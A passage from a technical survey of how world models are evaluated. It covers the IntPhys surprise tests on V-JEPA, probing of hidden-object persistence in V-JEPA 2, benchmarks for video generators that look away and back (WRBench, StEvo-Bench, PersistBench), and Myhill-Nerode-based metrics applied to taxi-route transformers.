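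On IntPhys, they took the lowest surprise over several context lengths for each starting frame. This filters out surprise at ordinary events, such as the ball rolling into view, because a longer context already contains them. On the other two tests, they chose the best context length separately for each property. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, note that taking the best of many settings raises scores when the results are noisy. For example, a model that guesses on 100 pairs averages 50 percent, but the best of five independent runs averages about 56 percent.

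How much the choice of context matters for V-JEPA is unclear. Garrido and colleagues report that a fixed two-frame context lowered its score only slightly. *Time-JEPA* (2026), which applied a two-frame context to all 2,048 GRASP pairs, measured only 50.7 percent for the original V-JEPA and 57.8 percent for a version with extra training on physical measurements over time. The studies may have used different model sizes, so the gap between 66 and 50.7 percent may not be due to context alone.

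Surprise test results can also depend on which layer's activations are used. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) computed surprise for V-JEPA 2 from different layers of its encoder and got better results on IntPhys with the middle layers than with the final ones.

### IntPhys 2

Bordes and colleagues built IntPhys 2 because V-JEPA had nearly solved the original. It has 1,416 videos of about ten seconds each, again in sets of four, with realistic lighting and backgrounds. Objects stay hidden for longer, and in many videos the camera hides them by moving behind a wall or turning away and back. The test adds solidity to the three original properties. In one set, a ball rolls straight down a path, which is possible when the path is clear but impossible when a brick blocks it.

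Models that did well on the first test fell close to chance on the second. The figures are accuracies in percent:

| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos 4B | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

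V-JEPA 2's score of 57.5 percent is the best of about a dozen runs with different settings. Bordes and colleagues ran each model once on the held-out set, where V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4 percent, or 97 of 172 pairs. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 49 to 64 percent, so this result could be due to guessing.

People had a harder task in one respect, since they judged single videos while the predictive models were given matched pairs. But the human figures are based on majority votes of three people, which removes many individual errors. The voting may partly explain why people did so much better here than on the original IntPhys. Bordes and colleagues also say that the artificial screens in the older test confused people.

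Limited memory explains some of the models' failure. V-JEPA did best with 16 frames at six frames per second, or 2.7 seconds of video, and Bordes and colleagues say that most of the videos are impossible to judge from so short a clip. V-JEPA 2 did best with eight seconds but scored only 57.5 percent, so a longer window was not enough by itself. Probes trained to tell possible from impossible videos did only somewhat better, at about 55 to 68 percent for every model in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026).

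### Motion that passes for surprise

Bordes and colleagues also plotted V-JEPA's surprise over time for a simple scene. Surprise rose when a ball entered and sped up. When the ball should have reappeared from behind an obstacle, surprise was no higher in the impossible videos than in the possible ones. The peak came from the ball's movement, though a single curve viewed alone would have looked like a reaction to something odd.

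Xie and Alanwar found the same problem using films of magic tricks in which human viewers had rated the moments of surprise. They tried six ways of calculating surprise from V-JEPA 2, and none matched the viewers' ratings better than a simple measure of how much was moving.

Comparing paired videos of possible and impossible events controls for the ordinary movement in both, but the violation itself may involve unusual motion. An object that teleports in plain view crosses the picture between two frames, which almost never happens in natural video. *LeWorldModel* (2026) compares teleporting with a sudden change in an object's colour. This helps separate physical violations from changes in appearance, but not from unusual motion, because only teleporting moves the object.

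Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, addressed the problem by transforming whole videos. Mirroring a video from left to right keeps its physics plausible, but turning it upside down or playing it backwards makes the physics implausible if gravity or momentum is involved. All three changes preserve the overall statistics of motion.

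On GRASP, V-JEPA's surprise rose for upside-down and backward videos but not for mirrored ones, as expected if the model understood gravity and inertia. On IntPhys, surprise rose only for the mirrored videos, even though mirroring does not violate physics. The GRASP result for upside-down videos has another possible explanation, because a floor at the top of the picture is odd in every frame. This explanation does not apply to the backward videos, which contain the same frames as the originals.

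Appearance is also far easier to read from these models than physical plausibility. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of the largest version of V-JEPA 2. The probes identified which of four visual styles a clip had about 98 percent of the time, but distinguished possible from impossible events only 58 percent of the time, where chance was 50 percent. The study notes that the two figures are not on the same scale, and that a probe's accuracy does not show whether the model's own prediction error responds to impossible events.

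### Comparing a prediction with two worlds

A surprise score for a whole video combines surprise about the hidden object with surprise about everything else in the scene. Xie and Alanwar (October 2026) instead examined only the predictor's output for the hidden region, at every step after the object disappeared from view.

The researchers rendered a ball moving along a row at constant speed, with up to four distracting rectangles elsewhere. At a certain frame, the ball either continues or vanishes. The two versions form a minimal pair, identical before that frame and different afterwards only in the band where the ball would be. From that frame on, they removed this band from the encoder's input and had the predictor fill it in. They did not train or adjust either network.

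The encoder also processed both complete versions, giving two reference sets of activations for the hidden region, z_present and z_absent. A prediction ẑ closer to z_present counts as "present". The researchers report the share of 60 scenes counted as "present" in each 0.27-second interval, the time covered by one of the model's two-frame units.

A yes-or-no decision hides how close the call was. The signed distance measures that:

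e = (‖ẑ − z_absent‖₁ − ‖ẑ − z_present‖₁) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖₁

If the references are 10 units apart and the prediction is 12 units from the absent world and 11.8 from the present one, e is (12 − 11.8)/10, or +0.02. The decision is therefore "present", by a small margin. A negative e means the prediction is closer to the absent world.

Three controls show what to compare these numbers with:

- In the never-shown control, the ball never appears. Any "present" decisions here are bias in the method.
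- In the exit control, a ball moves along the same row but leaves the picture just as the region becomes hidden. A model that only registers that there was a ball somewhere will respond to this as it does to the real test.
- The copy-last-view control replaces the prediction with the encoder's activations from the last visible moment. This is the no-change baseline in another form.

### What the predictor keeps

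Xie and Alanwar tested three sizes of V-JEPA 2, called ViT-L, ViT-H and ViT-g. ViT-H, the middle size, at first placed a moving ball in the hidden region in 92% of scenes. At the next step, 0.27 seconds later, it did so in 0%. The percentage rose to 18% at the following step and then stayed near zero. In the control, where the ball was never shown, the percentage began at 30% and also fell to 0%, so the initial 92% includes some bias. The percentage fell about as fast for the smallest and largest models.

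The researchers added a third reference world, in which the ball had stopped where it was last visible. Most of ViT-H's predictions from 0.8 seconds on were still closest to the world with no ball, so the predictor had not simply misjudged how far the ball had rolled.

Results were better for stationary balls. From about half a second on, ViT-H kept the ball in 41 percent of scenes on average, and the other two models kept it in 16 and 13 percent. The rate for the never-shown control was at most 7 percent. But copying the last view gives the right answer 97 to 98 percent of the time, far more often than any of the three models did.

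V-JEPA 2's training may explain part of this. Its developers hid about 90 percent of each training clip, in blocks that stayed hidden from beginning to end. In the main test, nearly everything around the ball remained visible, so the predictor could fill the gap with nearby background. Xie and Alanwar therefore repeated the test with a block hidden throughout and 90 percent of the remaining context removed. ViT-H now kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, with shares between 0.87 and 1.00, while the control was near zero after the first step. ViT-L and ViT-g still lost it within 0.3 seconds.

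Another experiment supports the idea of local filling-in. The researchers left the last four frames of the band visible, showing the ball. Someone who saw the ball at both ends of the gap would infer that it had been there in between. ViT-H's prediction changed only at the hidden step next to the reveal, and only from 0.00 to 0.15.

The "absent" decision also hides a weak trace of the ball in the prediction. The signed distance moved only from +0.014 to −0.030 as the share fell from 0.92 to 0.00, while the never-shown control was at −0.094. To measure the trace, Xie and Alanwar projected the prediction onto the line between the two worlds, so that 0 means absent and 1 means present. Half a second after the ball disappeared, the prediction was at 0.43, compared with 0.14 for the never-shown control and 0.87 for a copy of the last view. The exit control was close to the never-shown control,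 so the trace is specific to this ball in this place.

A trace like this can be enough for a high benchmark score. An example is a set of four videos that begin with or without a ball and end with or without one, scored only by errors along that line. If there was a ball at first, the prediction is at 0.43, so the error is 0.57 when the ball reappears and 0.43 when it does not. If there was no ball, the prediction is at 0.14, so the error is 0.14 when none appears and 0.86 when one does. The errors add up to 0.43 + 0.86 = 1.29 for the impossible videos and 0.57 + 0.14 = 0.71 for the possible ones. Because the impossible total is higher, the whole set counts as correct under the relative rule in IntPhys. Comparing each possible video with each impossible one gives three right answers out of four. The set gets these scores even though the prediction, after a ball went out of sight, was closer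 to the outcome without the ball than to the one with it.

### The encoder has the information

Probes can still find a ball in a closed box from the encoder's activations when the predictor's output contains almost no information about it. But the encoder processes the whole clip at once, so its activations for the closed box can include information from earlier frames that show the ball. The result therefore does not show that the encoder carries a memory from one clip to the next.

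The predictor's output also retains information about the past. A new probe trained on that output could tell scenes with a ball in the box from the control scenes at least 99 percent of the time. But the output lacks the pattern the encoder normally uses to represent a ball at that position. Someone who used the predictor to plan a robot's next move would get a prediction that looked like an empty box, unless they also trained a special decoder.

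The loss occurs earlier with real hands. The researchers added a synthetic coin to films of open palms closing. Probes on the encoder detected the coin 75 to 89 percent of the time while the palm was open, but only 56 to 59 percent once it closed.

### Other kinds of predictor

Xie and Alanwar adapted the test to VideoMAE, which reconstructs pixels, and to NVIDIA's Cosmos, which predicts video one token at a time. VideoMAE kept almost nothing, as its larger version reconstructed the biggest ball for only 0.3 seconds and its smaller versions fell short of that.

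The researchers measured how much more probable Cosmos made a ball than no ball when a box opened, then subtracted the same figure for an exit control. They reported the difference in nats, each of which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. When the box had stayed still for 1.07 or 2.13 seconds, Cosmos favoured the ball by 20.7 and 18.7 nats more than in the control. When the box had moved with the ball inside, the figures were −2.7 and −10.3, so there was no sign that Cosmos had kept track of the ball.

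This result depended on the choice of control. Having seen a ball made Cosmos more likely to predict one, wherever the ball had gone. After 1.07 seconds, the moving box had an advantage of 20.1 nats over a box that had never held a ball, which looks like memory, but Cosmos was at least as likely to put a ball in the box when the ball had left the picture.

### Training that raises the benchmark score

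Xie and Alanwar then trained the ViT-H predictor for 3,000 steps on rendered scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens. The training hid the inside of the opened box, so the predictor had to predict what was there. Afterwards it placed the ball in the box in every test scene, with the ball hidden for up to 2.93 seconds, and almost never did so in the controls. With backgrounds from natural video, it placed the ball in the box in 85 to 97 percent of test scenes. Its accuracy on IntPhys rose from 84.2 to 93.3 percent.

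A higher score on a test of hidden objects does not by itself show that a model has learned that hidden objects persist. One model did learn this, and its score improved. But when the researchers repeated the training on similar scenes without singling out the inside of the box, accuracy rose to an average of 94.3 percent, even though the model did not reliably keep a ball in a closed box.

They also trained one version on scenes where nothing moved, and another on scenes where every object jumped to a random place in every frame, so only the background persisted. The table gives averages over three training runs for each version. The last column is the share of test scenes in which the predictor kept a moving ball 1.07 seconds after it was last visible.

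| Training of ViT-H | IntPhys, two context frames (%) | IntPhys, lowest surprise over contexts (%) | Moving ball kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2 | 70.0 | 0.03 |
| Moving objects | 94.3 | 93.3 | 0.88 |
| Static objects | 93.8 | 90.6 | 0.18 |
| Objects that jump at random | 88.7 | 91.0 | 0.58 |

With two context frames, the model trained on static scenes scores nearly as well as the one trained on moving objects and about five points better than the one trained on jumping objects, but it is the worst of the three at keeping track of a hidden moving ball. When the score is instead the lowest surprise over contexts, the static and jumping models tie. Even training on objects that never persist improved the benchmark score, so some of the gain probably comes from adapting to rendered scenes.

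The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In another experiment, the researchers trained both the encoder and the predictor on films of real hands. The resulting models could tell a hand that had closed on a coin from one that had held a coin earlier and from one that had never held one. They could also do this in films of people absent from the training data, though there were only four such events. But on IntPhys, these models scored 27.2 and 30.6 percent, well below chance.

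A model trained to predict activations can retain hidden objects for longer than the original V-JEPA 2 does. Xie and Alanwar continued training ViT-L on natural video with blocks hidden for the whole clip, as in its original training, and it then retained a moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds after it was hidden. When the training also included regions that became hidden partway through, along with some container scenes, the predictor tended to leave the ball where it had last been visible. Xie and Alanwar do not know which difference from the original training caused the longer retention.

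### Limits of the container experiments

All the curves for hidden balls come from one renderer, with one row, one speed and 60 scenes per point (30 for Cosmos). The container training used the same renderer as the test, so perfect accuracy there is unsurprising. The training may also have taught the predictor to assume that a ball is always present. When the last frames showed that no ball was there, the trained predictor still placed one in the gap in at least 65 percent of scenes for the first 1.6 seconds.

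The model trained on jumping objects kept a hidden stationary ball in 88 to 100 percent of scenes, although only the background had persisted in its training. This is a further reason to doubt the new test, which on this renderer cannot distinguish learned persistence from familiarity with the scenes combined with copying. Xie and Alanwar would also like to run the test on a model with built-in memory, to check that a system known to keep hidden objects gets a perfect score.

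Xie and Alanwar's version of the published IntPhys scoring rule does not reproduce the published results. Under the lowest-surprise rule, they get 70.0 percent for ViT-H, while other studies report 87 to 98 percent for V-JEPA models. Garrido and colleagues also varied the frame rate and the length of each stretch of video, which Xie and Alanwar did not. The ranking may therefore change between rules because of this implementation rather than IntPhys itself. The finding that training can raise the score without teaching containment holds under both rules. On IntPhys 2, the container training had no visible effect. ViT-H scored 52.8 to 54.0 percent before it and 51.2 to 54.2 percent afterwards, depending on the context length.

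## Generated video in which the camera looks away and returns

Xie and Alanwar had to read V-JEPA 2's prediction about a hidden region from its activations. A video generator outputs its predictions as video, so a tester can hide part of a scene, reveal it again and look at the result. The usual test starts with a picture and a description of an event, such as a cat jumping from a bedroom floor onto the bed. The camera turns away during the jump and then turns back. If the generator has kept track of the event, the cat will be on the bed.

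For a return to be correct, the object has to come back, it has to be the same object, and its state has to have advanced as it would have in view. *World Observer* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2026) names four types of failure. A "frame-locked" object stays in the picture even though the camera has turned away. A "lost" object never comes back. A "frozen" object comes back in the state it had when it left view, and an "impostor" comes back in a plausible state that doesn't fit what happened.

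Their own system shows that one of these results can improve while the other gets worse. It generates the ordinary view together with a 360-degree video of the surroundings. Without the 360-degree video, objects left and returned at the right times more often (the score rose from 0.580 to 0.674), but their hidden movement matched the intended movement less well (the score fell from 0.531 to 0.387). The 360-degree video also changes what a good score means, because it keeps the object in the system's own view throughout. It serves as an outside record, much like the positions a language model writes down in a chain of thought.

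### Six scores in WRBench

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, introduced a test called WRBench in June 2026. It combines 25 families of scenes with four kinds of event, in which an object moves, changes where it is, does both or does neither. They used it to produce 9,600 videos from 23 generators, and gave six scores:

1. Requested-camera precision compares the camera path the tester asked for with the path that another program reconstructs from the video.
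2. Prompt-camera alignment checks only whether the camera turned in the intended direction, so it also works for generators that take instructions as text.
3. Visual integrity compares image features across frames to catch cuts, vanished objects and collapsing shapes.
4. Visible consistency measures whether the event looks right while the object is in view.
5. Re-observation support is the share of videos in which the object disappears from view and returns clearly enough to judge.
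6. Re-observed consistency measures whether the object is right after it returns.

Visible and re-observed consistency each have one figure for position and another for state, such as whether a blanket is folded.

Re-observation support also determines which videos receive a re-observed score. A vision-language model checks that the object was hidden for long enough, came back, and is identifiable. Only 2,073 of the 9,600 videos passed. The rest have no re-observed score, since a video in which the object was never hidden provides no evidence about whether the generator could keep track of it.

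A second model, Qwen-3.5-9B, then answers fixed yes-or-no questions about the video. WRBench uses the probability of "yes" instead of the answer itself:

p_yes = exp(L_yes) / (exp(L_yes) + exp(L_no))

Here L_yes and L_no are the judge's combined scores for the tokens that mean yes and no. For a question about a failure, the probability of yes is subtracted from 1. If the judge gives yes a probability of 0.8 for "Is the cat on the bed?" and 0.3 for "Is the cat still on the floor?", the video scores (0.8 + 0.7)/2, or 0.75. Because the score averages probabilities, an average of 0.65 does not mean that 65 percent of returns were right. A judge that gave yes and no equal probability on every question would score every video 0.5.

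To check the automatic scores, Lu and colleagues released 2,547 human verdicts on 1,156 pairs of videos, each stating which video was better in one respect. For re-observed state, the judge's score differences had a rank correlation of 0.66 with people's preferences over 136 pairs, and in eight of those pairs the judge gave the higher score to the video people liked less. For visible position, the correlation was only 0.39. These checks support using the scores to compare videos, but they provide little evidence that the absolute scores are accurate, because a judge that halved every score would rank the videos in the same order.

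### Good pictures with wrong outcomes

The generators with the best visible scores rarely produced a return that could be judged:

| Generator | Visible state | Judgeable returns (%) | Re-observed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hailuo 2.3 | 0.759 | 6.3 | 0.642 |
| LingBot World, camera version | 0.735 | 6.0 | 0.663 |
| InSpatio World 14B | 0.668 | 62.3 | 0.664 |
| Gen3C | 0.558 | 73.0 | 0.640 |
| HyDRA | 0.500 | 33.2 | 0.445 |

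Hailuo and LingBot usually kept the object on screen. HyDRA followed the requested camera path more precisely than any other generator but had the lowest re-observed state score. In one video, it replaced a backyard with a city plaza when the camera turned. Turning the camera in one direction rather than the other raised the rate of judgeable returns from 13 to 40 percent but changed the re-observed state score by less than 0.01.

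Gen3C, InSpatio and HyDRA have an advantage because they receive a source video that already contains the scene's appearance and some of its movement. When they show the right outcome, they may be reproducing what was in that video instead of inferring what happened out of view.

Lu and colleagues conclude that when an object comes back into view, current generators show it in the same state as when it left. This fits one of their examples well, in which a cup that should have fallen over while out of view came back upright. But other examples show different failures, such as a seated person who came back as two crouching figures.

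The average scores also suggest that freezing is only part of the problem. Scores for re-observed state averaged 0.668 when an object moved, 0.547 when it changed in place, 0.603 when it did both and 0.618 when it did neither. A generator that froze the scene should have done best when the object did neither, because there was nothing to update. Either the generators also altered objects that should have stayed the same, or the judge's scores depended on something besides the object's state.

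### The denominator problem

Suppose a generator makes 100 videos. The target returns in 40 of them, and its state is right in 26 of those 40. Accuracy is 26/40, or 0.65, among the videos where the target returns, and 26/100, or 0.26, among all the videos. The first figure doesn't reflect how rarely the target returns, while the second counts the camera's failure to turn back as a failure to keep track of the target. If the other 60 targets had also returned, accuracy could have been anywhere from 0.26 to 0.86.

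The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. A second generator that returned the target in only ten of 100 videos and got eight right would score 0.80 among returns and 0.08 overall. It would rank above the first generator among returns, perhaps because it returned only the easiest targets, but far below it overall.

This problem affects WRBench's best-known result. In a camera-controlled version of Alibaba's Wan 2.1, the score for re-observed state fell from 0.66 to 0.62 as the model grew from 1.3 billion to 14 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues cite this as evidence that generators do not learn to track hidden events through ordinary scaling. But the two scores come from different sets of videos, 69 of the smaller model's 500 and 91 of the larger model's 500.

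Suppose the larger model matched the smaller one on the same 69 videos and also returned the target in 22 others. If those 22 averaged 0.51, the larger model's average score would be 0.621, compared with 0.657 for the smaller model, which is the difference WRBench found. Multiplying each model's average by its share of judgeable returns puts the larger model ahead, at 0.113 against 0.091. Chance could also explain much of the 0.036 difference in average score. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.03.

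A fairer comparison would use only the scenes in which both models returned the target. Without that comparison, the result is no evidence that the larger model tracked hidden changes better, and only weak evidence that it tracked them worse.

### Cardboard, curtains and darkness

*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, March 2026) introduced a test called StEvo-Bench. Its 225 tasks include a burning fuse, a deflating air mattress and a silkworm eating a leaf. For generators that take only a picture and text, the prompt hides the event by asking for someone to hold up cardboard, a curtain to fall, or the lights to go out. For generators with camera controls, the tester turns the view away and back.

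Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judges the videos. It first checks that the event started and that something hid it. Three further checks ask whether the process advanced while hidden, whether anything physically impossible happened, and whether the scene stayed coherent. A success must pass all of them. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Generator | State advanced | Coherent | Physically plausible | Success |
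|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 17.4 | 66.5 | 82.6 | 8.7 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 13.1 | 69.7 | 85.5 | 8.1 |
| Genie 3 | 2.9 | 27.3 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 0.0 | 88.2 | 72.2 | 0.0 |
| Gen3C | 0.0 | 82.4 | 30.6 | 0.0 |

HY-WorldPlay has the highest coherence score in the study, although no process in its videos ever advanced while out of view. A frozen scene is easy to keep coherent, so averaging the three checks would give a generator credit for freezing the scene.

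Ma and colleagues also ran Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro with nothing hidden. The process then advanced in 84.6 percent of videos on average, and 46.2 percent were full successes. Hiding the process therefore accounts for most of the cases in which it stopped, but not for most failures overall, since more than half of the videos failed at least one check even with nothing hidden. The camera-controlled generators, Genie 3 and LingBot, rarely continued an event, and when they did, they tended to ignore the instruction to turn. When a rocket took off, for example, the camera tilted up to follow it.

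The denominator for the success rates is unclear here too. Ma and colleagues say they score only videos that pass the first two checks. But CogVideoX 1.5 hid the scene in only 22 percent of tasks, or about 50 of 225. With one video per task, a single success among those 50 would give a success rate of 2 percent, yet the published rate is 0.5 percent. The published rates therefore seem to be shares of all tasks. If so, Veo 3's success rate among videos that passed both checks would be between 10.7 and 12.5 percent.

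The automatic judge may also penalise some correct videos. Under its coherence instructions, a video fails if the object's state jumps "with no visible transition", such as an ice cube that is suddenly melted. But if an ice cube melts behind a curtain, a correct video should show it already melted when the curtain rises.

To check the judge, three people labelled 180 of the videos. On whether the state had advanced, the judge agreed with a person 79.5 percent of the time, while people agreed with one another 74.7 percent of the time. These figures overstate reliability because nearly every answer is "no". Averaging the judge's accuracy on videos that people passed with its accuracy on those they failed gives 0.644, where 0.5 is chance. People scored only 0.623 against one another, so they also find the question hard to answer reliably. The gap between 85 percent in view and 13 to 17 percent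 out of view is too large for such errors to explain easily, but differences of a few points between generators mean little.

### A recording of what was out of view

Both of these tests rely on a judge's idea of what should have happened. *Can 4D Foundation Models Remember?* (He, Averbuch-Elor and Ma, 2026) uses real recordings instead. Its test, PersistBench, was released in September 2026 and consists of 2,000 pairs of videos cut from 360-degree footage. A 360-degree camera records in every direction, so the same footage can provide one ordinary view that loses sight of, for example, a motorcycle and another that follows it throughout. The model receives the first view and must generate the second.

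PersistBench has three scores. Permanence is the share of frames in which tracking software finds the object and a vision-language model confirms that it is the right one. Appearance compares image features of the generated and real objects. Motion continuity measures how far the generated object is from its real position, and averages

exp(−d / √A)

over frames, where d is the distance between the two centres in the picture and A is the real object's average area. If an object covers 10,000 pixels, √A is 100, so an error of 50 pixels scores 0.61 and an error of 100 pixels scores 0.37.

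Eleven of the 12 models produced results for both visible and hidden objects, and all eleven did substantially worse when the object was hidden. For moving objects, the scores of four of them were, in percent:

| Model | Permanence, in view | Permanence, hidden | Continuity, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen3C | 96.1 | 87.1 | 64.6 |
| TrajectoryCrafter | 99.7 | 77.8 | 56.5 |
| Argus | 99.0 | 62.4 | 59.9 |
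| 4DGT | 96.2 | 3.9 | 61.1 |

4DGT almost never kept a hidden object, but its continuity score is close to Gen3C's. The score counts only frames in which the tracker found something to follow, so it doesn't drop when an object vanishes.

Gen3C kept objects consistent well in PersistBench and WRBench, but it never advanced a hidden process in StEvo-Bench. It stores the positions of surfaces it has seen and projects them into each new view. This helps it bring an object back, but those stored positions cannot show how far a mattress has deflated since it was last seen. The comparison is inexact because PersistBench supplies a video as input, while StEvo-Bench supplies only a single picture.

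Real footage shows what happened, but this is only one possible outcome. If a cyclist turns or stops after leaving the picture, a model that reasonably continues the cyclist's path in a straight line will lose points. The object is also out of view at the start of the input, so part of the hidden score may depend on inferring where it was before the model had seen it, rather than on memory.

### Returns that look right without memory

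A generator can show the right outcome without having tracked the event. In the cat example, the prompt mentions a jump onto the bed, so a generator that kept no information about the room and redrew it from the prompt would probably still put a cat on the bed.

The earlier frames may also remain available to the generator, as earlier events do in a text transcript. Choi and colleagues test generators on clips short enough to fit entirely in the model's context. This rules out limited context as the cause of a failure, but it also lets the generator use frames from before the camera turned away to generate the view when it returns.

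A model can pass this kind of test by copying the last view if nothing should have changed. In StEvo-Bench, VMem, a model with built-in memory, reproduced the first frame quite accurately but did not advance the event. A score for whether an object returned can also miss a change of identity. In *MemoBench*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) test 360 real and synthetic scenes, and their reappearance score uses software that searches each frame for an object matching a text description of the target. If the target is a glass, a different glass could pass. They also warn that generators without camera controls can look consistent because they barely move the view.

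A generator might also have learned that actions usually succeed. Suppose a robot's hand closes just beside a cup as the camera turns away. If most of the generator's training videos show successful grasps, it may show the cup in the hand when the camera turns back. This bias would produce the right result whenever the grasp had worked, so a test needs failed actions as well as successful ones. StEvo-Bench scores only events that started properly, so the bias would barely lower a generator's score.

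Failures are ambiguous as well, since a generator can hold information in its activations that it does not draw.

Minimal pairs would rule out several of these explanations. Two videos could have the same prompt and the same period of darkness, but one would start with an air mattress whose valve is open and the other with the valve closed. A generator that copied the last view would leave both mattresses full, and one that redrew the scene from the prompt would draw both the same way. To show one flat and one full, a generator would have to use what the videos had shown before the lights went out. WRBench comes close to this test because its four kinds of event share a scene, but their prompts also differ.

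## Consistency across histories, detours and new tasks

A minimal pair tests whether a system's answer changes when the world state does. The reverse test uses two different histories that end in the same state. For example, a system that tracks the ball should answer every later question the same way whether cups 1 and 2 swapped twice or not at all.

A system can answer most single questions correctly and still fail this test. Suppose it answers 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly after either history, and its errors are independent. Its two answers to a question are both right 81 percent of the time and both wrong 1 percent of the time, so they match 82 percent of the time. The chance that it answers all of ten questions the same way after both histories is 0.82¹⁰, or about 14 percent.

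A test of coherence must check that the system responds differently to histories that end in different states, as well as that its answers match for histories that end in the same state. If the test only checked for matching answers, a system that always answers "cup 1" would pass.

### Comparing what can happen next

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned both checks into scores for networks that predict sequences. They relied on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about systems with finitely many states. Under this theorem, two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are possible after both.

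If two histories lead to different states, some continuation is possible after only one of them, but it may be several steps long. Suppose the ball is under cup 1 after the first history and under cup 2 after the second. Lifting cup 3 reveals nothing in either case. But swapping cups 2 and 3 and then finding the ball under cup 3 is possible only after the second history.

Checking whether a network's next step is legal can miss serious errors. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. When the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

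To define the scores, let W(s) be the set of continuations that are possible in the true world after history s. Let M(s) be the set that the model accepts, meaning that it gives every step a probability above 1 percent. The boundary between two histories is the set of continuations that are possible after the first but not the second, each cut off at the step that makes the difference. Call this boundary B_W for the true world and B_M for the model. Then

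recall = |B_W ∩ (M(s₁) \ M(s₂))| / |B_W|

precision = |B_M ∩ (W(s₁) \ W(s₂))| / |B_M|

The bars denote the size of a set, and the backslash means "but not". Recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

The distinction metric includes both figures for pairs of histories that end in different states. The compression metric uses pairs that end in the same state, so there are no real differences to find. A pair scores 1 if the model accepts the same continuations after both histories and 0 otherwise.

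A failure to distinguish two states counts for more than a failure on compression. If a model responds identically to two different states whatever happens next, it isn't using any record of the difference. But a model with an accurate record of the state can still fail on compression, because traces of the route may also affect its predictions. For example, if the model gives a legal turn a probability of 1.1 percent after one history and 0.9 percent after another that leads to the same state, the pair fails, even if the model ranks the turns in the same order both times.

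The compression metric is also strict. The researchers sample 30 continuations after one history and check each of them after the other history. The pair fails if even one continuation mismatches. If 2.3 percent of continuations mismatched independently, about half of all pairs would fail.

### The taxi networks

Vafa and colleagues applied these metrics to transformers trained on taxi routes in Manhattan, whose map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way street segments. Each transformer learned to predict the next turn from an origin, a destination and the turns so far ("north", "northeast" and so on), without being given the map.

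One network trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes through simulated traffic, and a third on random walks. In the detour test, the researchers sometimes replaced a network's turn with the legal turn that it ranked lowest, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The last two columns give the share of routes that were still valid:

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid with no detours | Valid with 10% of turns replaced |
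|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The detour test separates the three networks, which the next-turn test does not, and its results agree with the new metrics. Even the random-walk network has limits. When 75 percent of turns were replaced, only 51 percent of its routes were valid. It scored 100 percent on compression when the researchers compared only single next turns, but 50 percent when they compared longer continuations.

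The random-walk network had more parameters than the shortest-route network (1.5 billion against 89 million) and trained on more routes (91 million against 2.9 million). Size alone probably doesn't explain its advantage, because the traffic network also had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 31 million routes, but did no better on compression than the smallest network. Random walks also include many inefficient turns, so a network trained on them gets many examples of how a route can continue after one.

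To visualise the errors, Vafa and colleagues drew a map from 6,400 routes that the random-walk network generated. Their program added a street only when no real one allowed the turn. The resulting map included streets labelled northwest that headed east, and others that would have to pass over neighbouring streets. When the researchers took correct routes and changed turns at random, at the network's error rate, the map came out much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were more damaging than random ones would be.

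The metrics gave similar results in other domains. In the board game Othello, a network trained on tournament games scored 0.00 on compression, while one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle whose clues determined the answer. But when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements open, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and scored 0.21 on compression.

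### An accurate map and a lost driver

A network can have a largely accurate internal map even when the map drawn from its routes is impossible. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found such an internal map in the activations of the random-walk network. They could identify 99.6 percent of intersections with at least 90 percent accuracy. The network also used this information. When they changed the stored position to a different intersection next to the destination, the network chose the correct turn for the new position in 93 percent of 200 cases, compared with 8 percent when they substituted random intersections.

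One explanation for the illegal turns is that the network loses track of the taxi's position. The routes used to draw the strange map joined places a median of 32 moves apart, while training routes typically began nine moves from the destination. When the taxi was far from its destination on a long route, the activations that encode its position became weaker. Because thousands of intersections share a small part of the activation space, a weaker signal could let another intersection influence the choice of turn.

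Most of these confusions still led to legal turns, because intersections that allow the same turns have similar representations.

To test this explanation, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move. The share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, eliminating about two thirds of the failures. But success with detours rose only from 63.1 to 71.9 percent, and compression only from 0.524 to 0.691. Weak position signals therefore explain most of the failures on ordinary routes, but strengthening them leaves most of the detour and compression problems unsolved.

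The study also shows that a low compression score can reflect the difficulty of the journey ahead instead of a disagreement about the present state. In 94 of 146 pairs, the network failed the compression test even though the activations after both histories identified the same correct intersection. Moving the destination farther away, with the histories unchanged, lowered the score from 0.983 to 0.167.

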